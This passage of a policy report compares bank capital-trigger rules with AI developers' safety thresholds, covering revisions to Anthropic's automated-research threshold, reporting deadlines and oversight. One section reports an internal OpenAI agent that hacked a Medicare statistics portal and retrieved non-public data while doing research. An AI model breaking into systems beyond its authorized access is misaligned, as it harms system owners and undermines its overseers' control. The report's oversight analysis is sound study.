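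Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in October 2024, along with other specific testing rules. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right distance between a current model and a capability threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic was to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's results. The policy also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold.

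The company had already struggled to follow the rule. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its public record of policy updates that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Some of its tests had also omitted basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. These omissions make a model look less capable than it is, so they require a larger buffer.

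Anthropic kept the fourfold testing interval but doubled the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval made teams run tests often instead of running them well. In the formula, this lengthens the gap between tests but reduces measurement error, which can be worthwhile. But once the company had no required buffer, outsiders could no longer check whether the smaller error made up for the longer gap.

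Anthropic also turned one of its triggers for stronger safeguards into an early warning. The original policy required these safeguards if a model could survive and copy itself without human help. The October 2024 version replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally considered did not justify the stronger safeguards.

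### Safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires signatories to include a safety margin but does not fix its size. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk, usually based on a model's capabilities, and decide which tiers are acceptable. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have underestimated its capabilities, and the safeguards may fail or be easier to get around than expected.

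Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This estimate supplies the speed term in the formula. For instance, a developer that expects to reach the next tier in 9 to 18 months and needs 12 months to prepare the safeguards should start immediately, because it could reach the tier before the safeguards are ready.

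The Code therefore covers most of what a bank has to consider, but a developer can satisfy it with a small margin and an optimistic forecast. Although the EBA does not prescribe a number of percentage points either, a supervisor can compare a bank's proposed margin with decades of data on how fast capital ratios fall.

### The automated-research threshold

All these margins last less time if AI progress speeds up. A sixfold buffer lasts about six months at 35× a year, but only about three if the pace doubles. To get six months again, a developer would have to square the buffer to 36×. This is one reason to have a threshold for models that speed up AI research itself, which Anthropic added in October 2024. Once a model crosses it, the other thresholds may trigger too late.

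Anthropic has defined "dramatic acceleration" in several ways since then.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two years' growth in effective compute within one year | Average growth from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, plausibly due in large part to automation | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
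| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.1 | Both the expected rate without such help and the fastest sustained rate seen without it |

The 2025 definition had a unit, so a developer could in principle calculate whether two years of growth at 35× a year (35 × 35, or roughly 1,200×) had happened. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred only to "AI progress", which readers found ambiguous because it could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive.

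Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adopted the first meaning. Doubling what researchers can do does not necessarily double progress, since experiments also need computing power. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows 9× a year, so doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one, or 9 × 9 = 81×. Version 3.1 also added a separate way to cross the threshold, by having models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

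The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools only prevent a slowdown. Suppose the easy improvements have run out, and progress would have slowed from 9× a year to 3× without AI tools, but the tools have kept it at 9×. Two years of progress at the slower rate now take one year (3 × 3 = 9), which meets the April definition's speed test. The July definition also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate of the past, which means 81× a year (9 × 9), so the threshold is still far away. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, whereas steady progress may only continue the existing trend. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

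### Learning or moving the line

Anthropic published reasonable explanations for both 2026 revisions. The April version removed an ambiguity and added a second way to cross the threshold. The July version addressed a case that the earlier wording did not cover. The company was trying to define something that had never happened. The EBA also revised its guidelines after seeing how they worked in practice.

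The April revision ruled out reading the threshold as a measure of researcher productivity, which would probably have been met sooner. The July revision kept the existing comparison and added a second, which could only make the threshold harder to reach. It also required that continued progress "seems likely" to bring further acceleration, where the April version had said only that it "could". The new wording took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date of the model assessments in Anthropic's next risk report.

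According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), that report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which had seen the confidential version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

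The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a separate study of the company, in which METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The true pace could therefore be one and a half times the central estimate. For an alarm to be reasonably certain to go off before the true pace doubled, it would have to be set to trigger at an estimate of about 1.3. Such an alarm would have gone off by late September, when Anthropic's own published estimate was at least 1.5.

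The evidence is also hard for outsiders to examine. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models to the data raises one estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Better testing might not narrow the range. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

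In February 2026, Anthropic had already said that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It responded by writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, although it believed that they had not crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle measurement error, because the developer starts its response when it can no longer rule out a breach instead of waiting to confirm one. The reports still have to be convincing, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February case for very low risk did not adequately support its conclusion.

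Anthropic's disclosures in November 2026 are the best evidence that it was not simply avoiding the threshold. On 2 November, in documents for its planned stock market listing, the company warned that it might soon meet the threshold and admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Zinner reports that on 10 November Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It still did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

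The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. A forecast can give warning when measurements would come too late, and the EBA similarly wants banks to project their capital as well as report it. But the filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. A company that can use a private forecast to declare a threshold met could also use one to declare that the threshold is still far away.

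The company's changes look more like learning than evasion. Its reasons for them make sense, and it did eventually report a breach. But by then its policy no longer required it to stop, so it had less to lose by reporting. The same procedure would have let a less scrupulous company move a threshold whenever it came close to breaching it.

### Who may move a threshold

A bank must review its thresholds at least once a year, and it may propose new ones when its business or finances change. It has to justify the new thresholds to its supervisor, who must agree to them. The EBA guidelines are especially strict about changes during a crisis, when a bank has the strongest reason to want a lower threshold.

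In a system-wide crisis such as the Covid-19 pandemic, authorities may temporarily relax capital rules so that banks keep lending. Suppose they cut the example bank's buffer by one point, which lowers its floor from 9.5% to 8.5%. Under the formula, the threshold would then fall from 10.5% to 9.5%. Several respondents to the EBA's consultation argued that thresholds should fall with the requirements in this way, but the EBA refused to make this automatic. The relief is temporary, and a bank that lets its capital fall may struggle to rebuild it once the normal rules return.

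A supervisor may still agree to a lower threshold in justified cases. The new threshold must satisfy the five calibration factors, reflect a real change in the bank's business or finances, and not undermine the purpose of the relief. A bank therefore cannot get a lower threshold just because it is about to breach the old one. Capital thresholds must also stay above the bank's minimum requirements, including the bank-specific one.

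Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed. Nobody outside the company has to agree, and there is no minimum notice period. *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing from Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the November filing that warned of an imminent breach also said the company might rewrite the policy. Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must send the European Commission's AI Office any changes to their frameworks within five business days, but they do not need its approval first.

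For an AI developer, the equivalent of a financial crisis is a race in which a competitor is about to release a more powerful model. The developer will then want to relax its rules, and it may have a case for it if stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful. The EBA's approach suggests that this argument should not change the threshold. The developer could decide that competition justifies a weaker response, but it would still have to acknowledge the breach and explain its decision.

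A developer could also limit its own freedom to move a threshold, without waiting for a regulator to do so. After changing a definition, it could keep reporting results under the old one until an outside reviewer accepted the new one. Under this rule, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would have had to assess the July models against the April definition as well, and readers could have seen whether the new wording changed the result.

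## From a breach to a decision

When an indicator crosses its threshold, banks and AI developers both leave the response to their own leaders. A European bank has two business days to inform its board and its supervisor, while AI developers' own policies allow weeks or set no deadline.

### The European timetable

Suppose that on Thursday 5 November 2026 the example bank's CET1 ratio falls to 10.3%, below its threshold of 10.5%. Under the EBA guidelines, the bank has one business day, until Friday 6 November, to alert its management body (the EU's term for a bank's board or boards). It then has one more business day, until Monday 9 November, to notify its supervisor.

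The board then assesses the situation and decides whether to take recovery action. The guidelines say only that it should report its decision "promptly", but a separate EU regulation requires every recovery plan to set a time limit for this decision. If this bank's plan allows five business days from the alert, the board has until Friday 13 November.

If the board decides to act, it sends the supervisor an action plan with feasible recovery options and a timeline for repairing the breach. The example bank might plan to sell new shares and receive the money by mid-May 2027. The options need not come from the recovery plan and can include ordinary business measures.

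If the board decides not to act, it must explain why and, where appropriate, show how the indicator can recover without recovery measures. For example, the bank might have earned €250 million this year that it cannot count as capital until its auditors have verified the profit, which they expect to do by 11 December. Its capital would then rise from €5.15 billion to €5.4 billion. With risk-weighted assets of €50 billion, its CET1 ratio would rise from 10.3% to 10.8%. The supervisor can check the ratio in mid-December to see whether the board was right.

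The supervisor also checks how the board reached its decision. It looks at whether the bank escalated the breach properly and on time, whether managers at the right level discussed it, and whether their reasoning is transparent and sound. It can demand all the bank's indicators every month, or more often in a crisis, including those the bank has not breached, because they can show whether the trouble is spreading. If the December figures show a jump in non-performing loans, for instance, the expected €250 million will look less reassuring.

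The first guidelines, from 2015, mentioned only "timely submission" and set no fixed deadlines. The EBA replaced this wording in 2021 because some banks might wait too long before telling their supervisor, and because practice would differ between EU countries. The deadlines apply only to breaches. A bank that gets an amber warning follows its own procedures and doesn't have to notify anyone outside the bank.

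Two business days is still a long time in a bank run. If depositors withdraw €5 billion a day, the example bank could lose €10 billion, half of its liquid assets, before it has to inform its supervisor.

### The American version

The OCC's guidelines, now repealed, described good escalation without specifying a number of days. Banks had to report every trigger breach to senior management or the board, with enough information for them to take corrective action. The OCC handbook said that closer monitoring might be a sufficient response, but that the bank's leaders "should not consider a breach as business as usual". The plan had to name the people who would carry out the decision and provide for more frequent reports under stress, for example daily instead of monthly.

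American banks had to notify the OCC only of "significant" breaches. Each bank decided which breaches were significant, but its recovery plan had to explain how it would decide. Since examiners assessed the plan in normal times, a bank could not easily invent a convenient definition during a crisis.

The handbook also covered who made the decision. Managers of a bank's parent company often sit on the bank's board, and they may want something at odds with the bank's needs, such as a dividend that would drain its capital. The OCC therefore stressed that the decision should serve the bank, and warned that committees and delegations of authority that work in normal times may not work in recovery. A similar conflict arises at an AI developer if the executive who decides whether to pause is also responsible for the company's revenue.

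### Who decides at an AI developer

Anthropic weighs risk mainly through its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. These two also make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" about deployment and development plans. They promptly share their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

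The order differs from a bank's, where the board learns of a breach first and then decides. Anthropic's trustees receive regular briefings on training and test results, so a decision may not surprise them. But reversing a decision is harder than influencing one that hasn't been made yet.

As an important exception, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report if a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that a company's model adds little danger because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. A second approval is useful here because a company in a race will find the argument especially tempting. However, the requirement is weakened because the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, has a large say in what counts as a "major role".

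The policy also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. If the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The rule applies to risks from automated research and from models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, whereas a bank's deadline starts at the breach. Anthropic's staff could therefore debate for two months whether a model is significantly riskier before the 30 days start, and the company could keep using the model while they did.

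Staff can also report suspected violations of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports, and prompt notice when the company confirms one that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report unredacted. These rules make it harder for a project team with a launch date to hide a bad result, a problem that the bank guidelines hardly address.

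Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses alert thresholds that resemble a bank's amber warnings, and internal governance bodies review the company's response. Google DeepMind also says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a capability threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Neither framework sets a deadline for any of these steps.

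### The deadlines compared

Laws and official codes add some deadlines for AI developers, mostly for incidents that have already happened. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer two days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

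California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

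| Source | What starts the clock | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBA guidelines | Breach of any indicator | Management body | 1 business day |
| EBA guidelines | Alert to the management body | Supervisor | 1 more business day |
| OCC handbook (guidelines now repealed) | Breach of any trigger | Senior management or board | "Timely", no number of days |
| OCC handbook (guidelines now repealed) | Significant breach | OCC | No number of days |
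| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Public | 30 days |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Approval of a Risk Report | Board and Trust | "Promptly" |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks (2025) | Crossing a capability threshold | Internal review bodies | None |
| EU AI Act | Training compute reaches, or will reach, 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | 2 weeks |
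| EU Code of Practice | Awareness of a serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days |
| SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority | 24 hours |

A bank must report a falling capital ratio while it still has capital, but most legal deadlines for AI developers start only after something has gone wrong. The main exception is in the AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the Act's threshold for training compute. Lawmakers could write such a rule because compute is easy to count. A similar deadline for dangerous abilities would need a clear starting point, such as the day a model gets a specified score on a specified test.

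### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. No test score had crossed a threshold, but a developer could easily treat such a break-in as an indicator, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

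OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

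OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for almost two months. After its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company began to search its past training and evaluation runs for similar cases. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

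OpenAI therefore took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. A reporting deadline alone could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. But if OpenAI had followed the EBA timetable from 12 August, its board would have known by 13 August and the Australian government by 14 August, 27 days earlier than the government actually did. During those 27 days, OpenAI knew that outsiders could make a government server carry out instructions without a password, but the agency that ran the server did not. The flaw was still there when Services Australia investigated in September, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

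OpenAI waited because it wanted to investigate first and give the government a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The bank procedure avoids this problem by having a bank report a breach within two days, even if it doesn't yet understand the cause, and provide its analysis later.

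OpenAI also lost some goodwill because of the delay. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 23 September, before the company did. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response. Its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and the company conceded that it had botched the handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

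The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff for urgent review. If so, the EBA timetable could have started on the day of the breach, a Friday. The board would have heard by Monday 22 June and the government by Tuesday 23 June, 79 days before the email.

A reporting deadline also needs a definition of what to report. SB 53 would probably not have covered the Medicare breach, because most of the critical safety incidents it defines involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest involve a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the breach better. A five-day limit would have expired on 17 August.

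OpenAI decided that its agent's activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet the company's own criterion for disclosure because, as Smalley and Greig report, the activity "seemed consistent with public access". A government might still want to know that an agent had tried to get data that was not public.

Some filter is necessary, though. OpenAI's search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If only one run in a million raised an alarm, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. The OCC's approach would suit this problem. The developer would write the filter, and an outside body would examine it before there was anything to report.

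### What a duty to explain can achieve

A duty to explain inaction is useful even if nobody replies to the explanation, because it keeps a board from letting a breach pass without discussion. The directors have to record that they knew of the breach on a certain date and chose to carry on. Directors who disagree have an occasion to object, and if the bank later fails, investigators know whom to question.

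The explanation is even more useful if it includes a forecast. The example bank's board said that its ratio would reach 10.8% by 11 December, which the supervisor can check. An AI developer could make a similar forecast if its model scored above the threshold on a test of whether it can help make biological weapons. The company might justify continuing to use the model internally by predicting that a new filter will block 99% of harmful requests by the end of the month. Outside testers could then measure what the filter blocks. If the company wrote only that it considered the risk acceptable, nobody could show that it was wrong.

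Anthropic's Risk Reports already go beyond the bank rule in one respect, because the company publishes its reasons for continuing. It must say whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and why. It must also review whether certain past decisions to use riskier models internally still seem reasonable. The policy also calls for the company's future plans, but not for a forecast that would later show whether continuing had been a mistake.

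Capable people can write a plausible justification for almost anything, so how well a duty to explain works depends on who reads the explanation. A bank supervisor knows enough to challenge a weak explanation because it has already assessed the recovery plan, can demand all the indicators and sees comparable figures from other banks. It cannot order a bank to use a recovery option merely because of a breach, but it has separate legal powers over a bank that keeps weakening. If the breach concerns MREL (loss-absorbing capital and debt), the supervisor also informs the resolution authority.

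Even so, the guidelines don't say what should happen if the supervisor finds a bank's explanation unconvincing. One consultation respondent wanted the guidelines to require supervisors to monitor the repair of a breach and, where necessary, guide the use of supervisory measures. The EBA made no change, citing the dialogue between bank and supervisor and the bank's right to make the final decision.

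No reader of Anthropic's explanations has both the knowledge and the power of a bank supervisor. The board and the Trust have authority within the company, but they get most of their evidence from its staff. The Trust can reduce this dependence by requesting an external review, and it must approve the reviewer. The public sees a redacted report and can only protest.

External reviewers have the expertise, may see nearly everything and are free to publish their disagreement. But the policy requires a full external review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The comments may arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report, and after the chief executive has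 approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Reviewers still could not delay a decision, just as METR could publish its criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 report but could not make the company act on it.

Services Australia was in a weaker position than any of these readers. It could repair its own server, but it had no authority over OpenAI and no established contact there. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator that would use financial penalties to enforce standards for the most advanced developers. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the standards would require rapid notification of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. There is still no deadline for notification.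 EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the government's review asks officials to consider time-bound reporting but sets no reporting rule or start date.

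## Triggers that leave a choice and triggers that force action

A bank supervisor can challenge a board's reasons for doing nothing after a breach, but the board still decides. The EBA chose this arrangement, and its reasons make sense for an early warning. Banking law leaves the board less choice as a bank nears failure. Preset ratios determine when a bank must limit its dividends, when American regulators must normally close it, and when some of its bonds turn into capital.

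### Why a breach does not force a bank to act

The EBA does not want a breach to trigger action automatically, partly because of false alarms, which long lists of indicators make common. If each of the 17 indicators on the minimum list had a 5% chance of a false breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Real indicators tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but a bank that had to sell a subsidiary after every breach could still be forced into repeated, unnecessary sales.

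The right response also depends on the cause of the breach. Suppose a rule made the example bank sell €2 billion of company loans whenever its CET1 ratio fell below 10.5%. The ratio is now 10.3%, with €5.15 billion of capital against €50 billion of risk-weighted assets. If buyers pay 90% of the loans' value, the bank loses €0.2 billion of capital and sheds €2 billion of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio stays at 10.3%. In a recession, when many banks are selling, buyers might pay only 80%. The forced sale would then lower the ratio to 9.9%. The same sale could still help a bank that was short of cash.

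The OCC handbook, which the agency has since withdrawn along with its guidelines, also warned that selling assets at a loss can improve liquidity but erode capital. It concluded that a specific trigger "should not necessitate the execution of a particular option". In its example of a rogue trader's losses, the bank could issue new capital, sell businesses it did not need or make fewer loans. The bank also had to be ready to act when it was at risk, even if it had not breached any trigger.

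The OCC also kept some discretion for itself. Because it issued guidelines in 2016 rather than a regulation, it could decide whether to require a compliance plan from a bank that didn't meet them. Under a regulation, it would have had to require one.

Non-automaticity also allows thresholds to be set far above the point where a bank is in danger. At a CET1 ratio of 10.5%, the example bank still meets every legal requirement, so forcing it to sell a business would be excessive. The EBA wants banks to think of recovery options as normal tools instead of last resorts. It also cites non-automaticity as a reason not to lower thresholds automatically in a crisis. If every breach forced a sale, banks would push for thresholds so low that they would rarely breach them.

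### Limits on dividends and bonuses

The mildest of the binding triggers applies when a bank's capital falls into its combined buffer. Under Article 141 of the European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), as it stood at the end of 2020, the bank must calculate a "maximum distributable amount" and notify its supervisor. Until it does, it may not pay dividends, buy back shares, award bonuses or make payments on its riskiest bonds (Additional Tier 1).

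The calculation starts with the after-tax profit that the bank has not yet counted as capital. The bank multiplies this by a factor that depends on how much of its buffer is left. The directive divides the buffer into quarters, with factors of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 from the top quarter to the bottom.

The example bank's buffer runs from 6% (the 4.5% minimum plus the supervisor's extra 1.5%) to 9.5%, so each quarter of the buffer is 0.875 percentage points wide. The table assumes the bank has €250 million of new profit and meets its other capital requirements with weaker kinds of capital.

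| CET1 ratio | Factor | Most the bank may pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | No limit on new profit | €250 million |
| 8.625% to 9.5% | 0.6 | €150 million |
| 7.75% to 8.625% | 0.4 | €100 million |
| 6.875% to 7.75% | 0.2 | €50 million |
| 6% to 6.875% | 0 | Nothing |

At 8.4%, the bank could pay a total of €100 million to its shareholders, its staff and the holders of its riskiest bonds. Depositors and ordinary bondholders still get their money, because the limits do not cover payments whose suspension would count as a default.

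Limiting payouts suits an automatic trigger because a mistake does little lasting damage. The bank keeps the profit and can pay it out once its capital buffer is full again. The limits also affect the people with the most influence over how much risk the bank takes.

However, the payout limits can tighten sharply after a small loss. When the example bank's ratio slips from 9.5% to 9.49%, it has lost only €5 million of capital, but its maximum payout drops by €100 million. Banks therefore have a strong reason to stay out of a buffer that exists for them to use. The industry association AFME reports that only nine EU banks dipped into their buffers in 2020, despite the pandemic, and links this to the payout limits. But AFME represents banks that would like looser rules, and the European Central Bank suggested that banks mainly feared a credit rating downgrade.

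Even the EBA asked for a review of Article 141, partly to give supervisors limited discretion over payouts, according to the law firm CMS's *Opinion on the trigger, calculation and transparency of the maximum distributable amount* (2015). The EU later chose a compromise for banks that have too little capital and suitable debt to cover both MREL and the buffer. According to Better Regulation, a regulatory information service, the resolution authority may decide whether to limit payouts during the first nine months of such a breach, but generally must limit them after that.

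### Prompt corrective action

American law also restricts supervisors' discretion. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors often let failing institutions stay open, a practice known as forbearance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. It reported in *Bank Supervision* (1991) that in about half of the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problems. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks.

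GAO concluded in a companion document, also titled *Bank Supervision*, that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO proposed a "tripwire" system that would require prompt and forceful action. In December 1991, Congress passed a version called "prompt corrective action".

The law, part of the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking* title, sorts insured banks into five categories. The table shows the ratios in force in 2011, taken from GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Regulators have since raised some of them. To qualify for either of the top two categories, a bank must meet all of that category's ratios, including a Tier 1 capital ratio that the table omits.

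| Category | Total capital ratio | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The same, plus limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
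| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced share sale; no executive bonuses without approval |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | A receiver, normally within 90 days |

Tangible equity is roughly the owners' capital minus intangible items such as goodwill. A receiver takes control of the bank and sells it or winds it down.

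Regulators keep some choice in the middle categories. For a significantly undercapitalized bank, they can choose from a list of measures that includes dismissing directors and ending risky activities. But they must force a share sale or a merger, limit the interest the bank pays on deposits, and restrict its dealings with affiliated companies, unless they decide that these steps would not help. They may also treat an unsafe bank more strictly than its capital ratios require.

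The last category leaves the regulator much less choice. If a bank becomes critically undercapitalized on 1 January 2027, its regulator has until 1 April to appoint a receiver or, in some cases, a conservator, who runs the bank instead of closing it. The regulator may take a different action only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agrees, and it must document why that action would better limit losses to the deposit insurance fund. The exception expires after 90 days, on 30 June, unless the regulator justifies a new one.

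A final deadline comes about nine months after the breach. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average over the calendar quarter that follows, the regulator must appoint a receiver. The bank can avoid this only if it passes several tests, such as having a positive net worth and a falling share of bad loans, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

This reverses the default in the EBA guidelines, which let a bank that breaches an indicator take no action if it explains why. An American regulator that wants to spare a critically undercapitalized bank must give its reasons and get another agency to agree, and it must repeat both steps every 90 days. If a failure costs the fund more than a set amount, generally $50 million, an inspector general must also investigate how the regulator supervised the bank.

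### The record after 2008

Few banks failed in the years before 2007, so the financial crisis was the first serious test of these rules. GAO found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, and 46 had merged or closed at little or no cost to the insurance fund. Only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without entering these categories.

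The law was supposed to minimize losses to the fund, but all 270 bank failures caused a loss. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

This comparison cannot show what would have happened without the law, because all the banks in it were subject to that law. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the mandatory measures. Any failures prevented this way would not appear in the figures.

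The results do show that the trigger came too late. Nearly half of the banks that went through the process and failed had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Economists had warned of this in the 1990s. In studies that GAO cites, Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren found that capital ratios were likely to trigger intervention only after examiners knew of a bank's problems. David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King found that most banks with a significant risk of failure between 1984 and 1989 would not have been classified as undercapitalized under the later rules.

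Other indicators would have given earlier warning. GAO built a statistical model that added earnings, bad loans, liquid assets and unstable funding to capital. Its estimates for early 2008 put the chance of failure within a year at about 3% for healthy banks and about 20% for banks that later failed without triggering the capital rules. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised a typical bank's risk from 2.8% to 7.8%. Liquidity also matters because a run can close a bank before its capital ratio crosses any of these thresholds, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

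However, regulators had often identified problems before the banks failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a regulator's watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action, other than under the capital rules, until their last 180 days. Regulators did improve, and that share fell to about 22% among banks that failed later.

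These findings suggest two separate failures. Regulators often did not use their discretion while there was still time to help a bank, and the compulsory measures started when many banks were beyond help. A review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the capital rules appropriately but that a framework based on capital has inherent limits.

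Forcing regulators to act can still help, even when it happens late. State regulators who have to close a local bank often face heavy political pressure to keep it open, and officials told GAO that the law helped them resist. The 90-day deadline also gave the FDIC time to let possible buyers examine the bank's books, and they then offered more.

### Bonds that turn into capital

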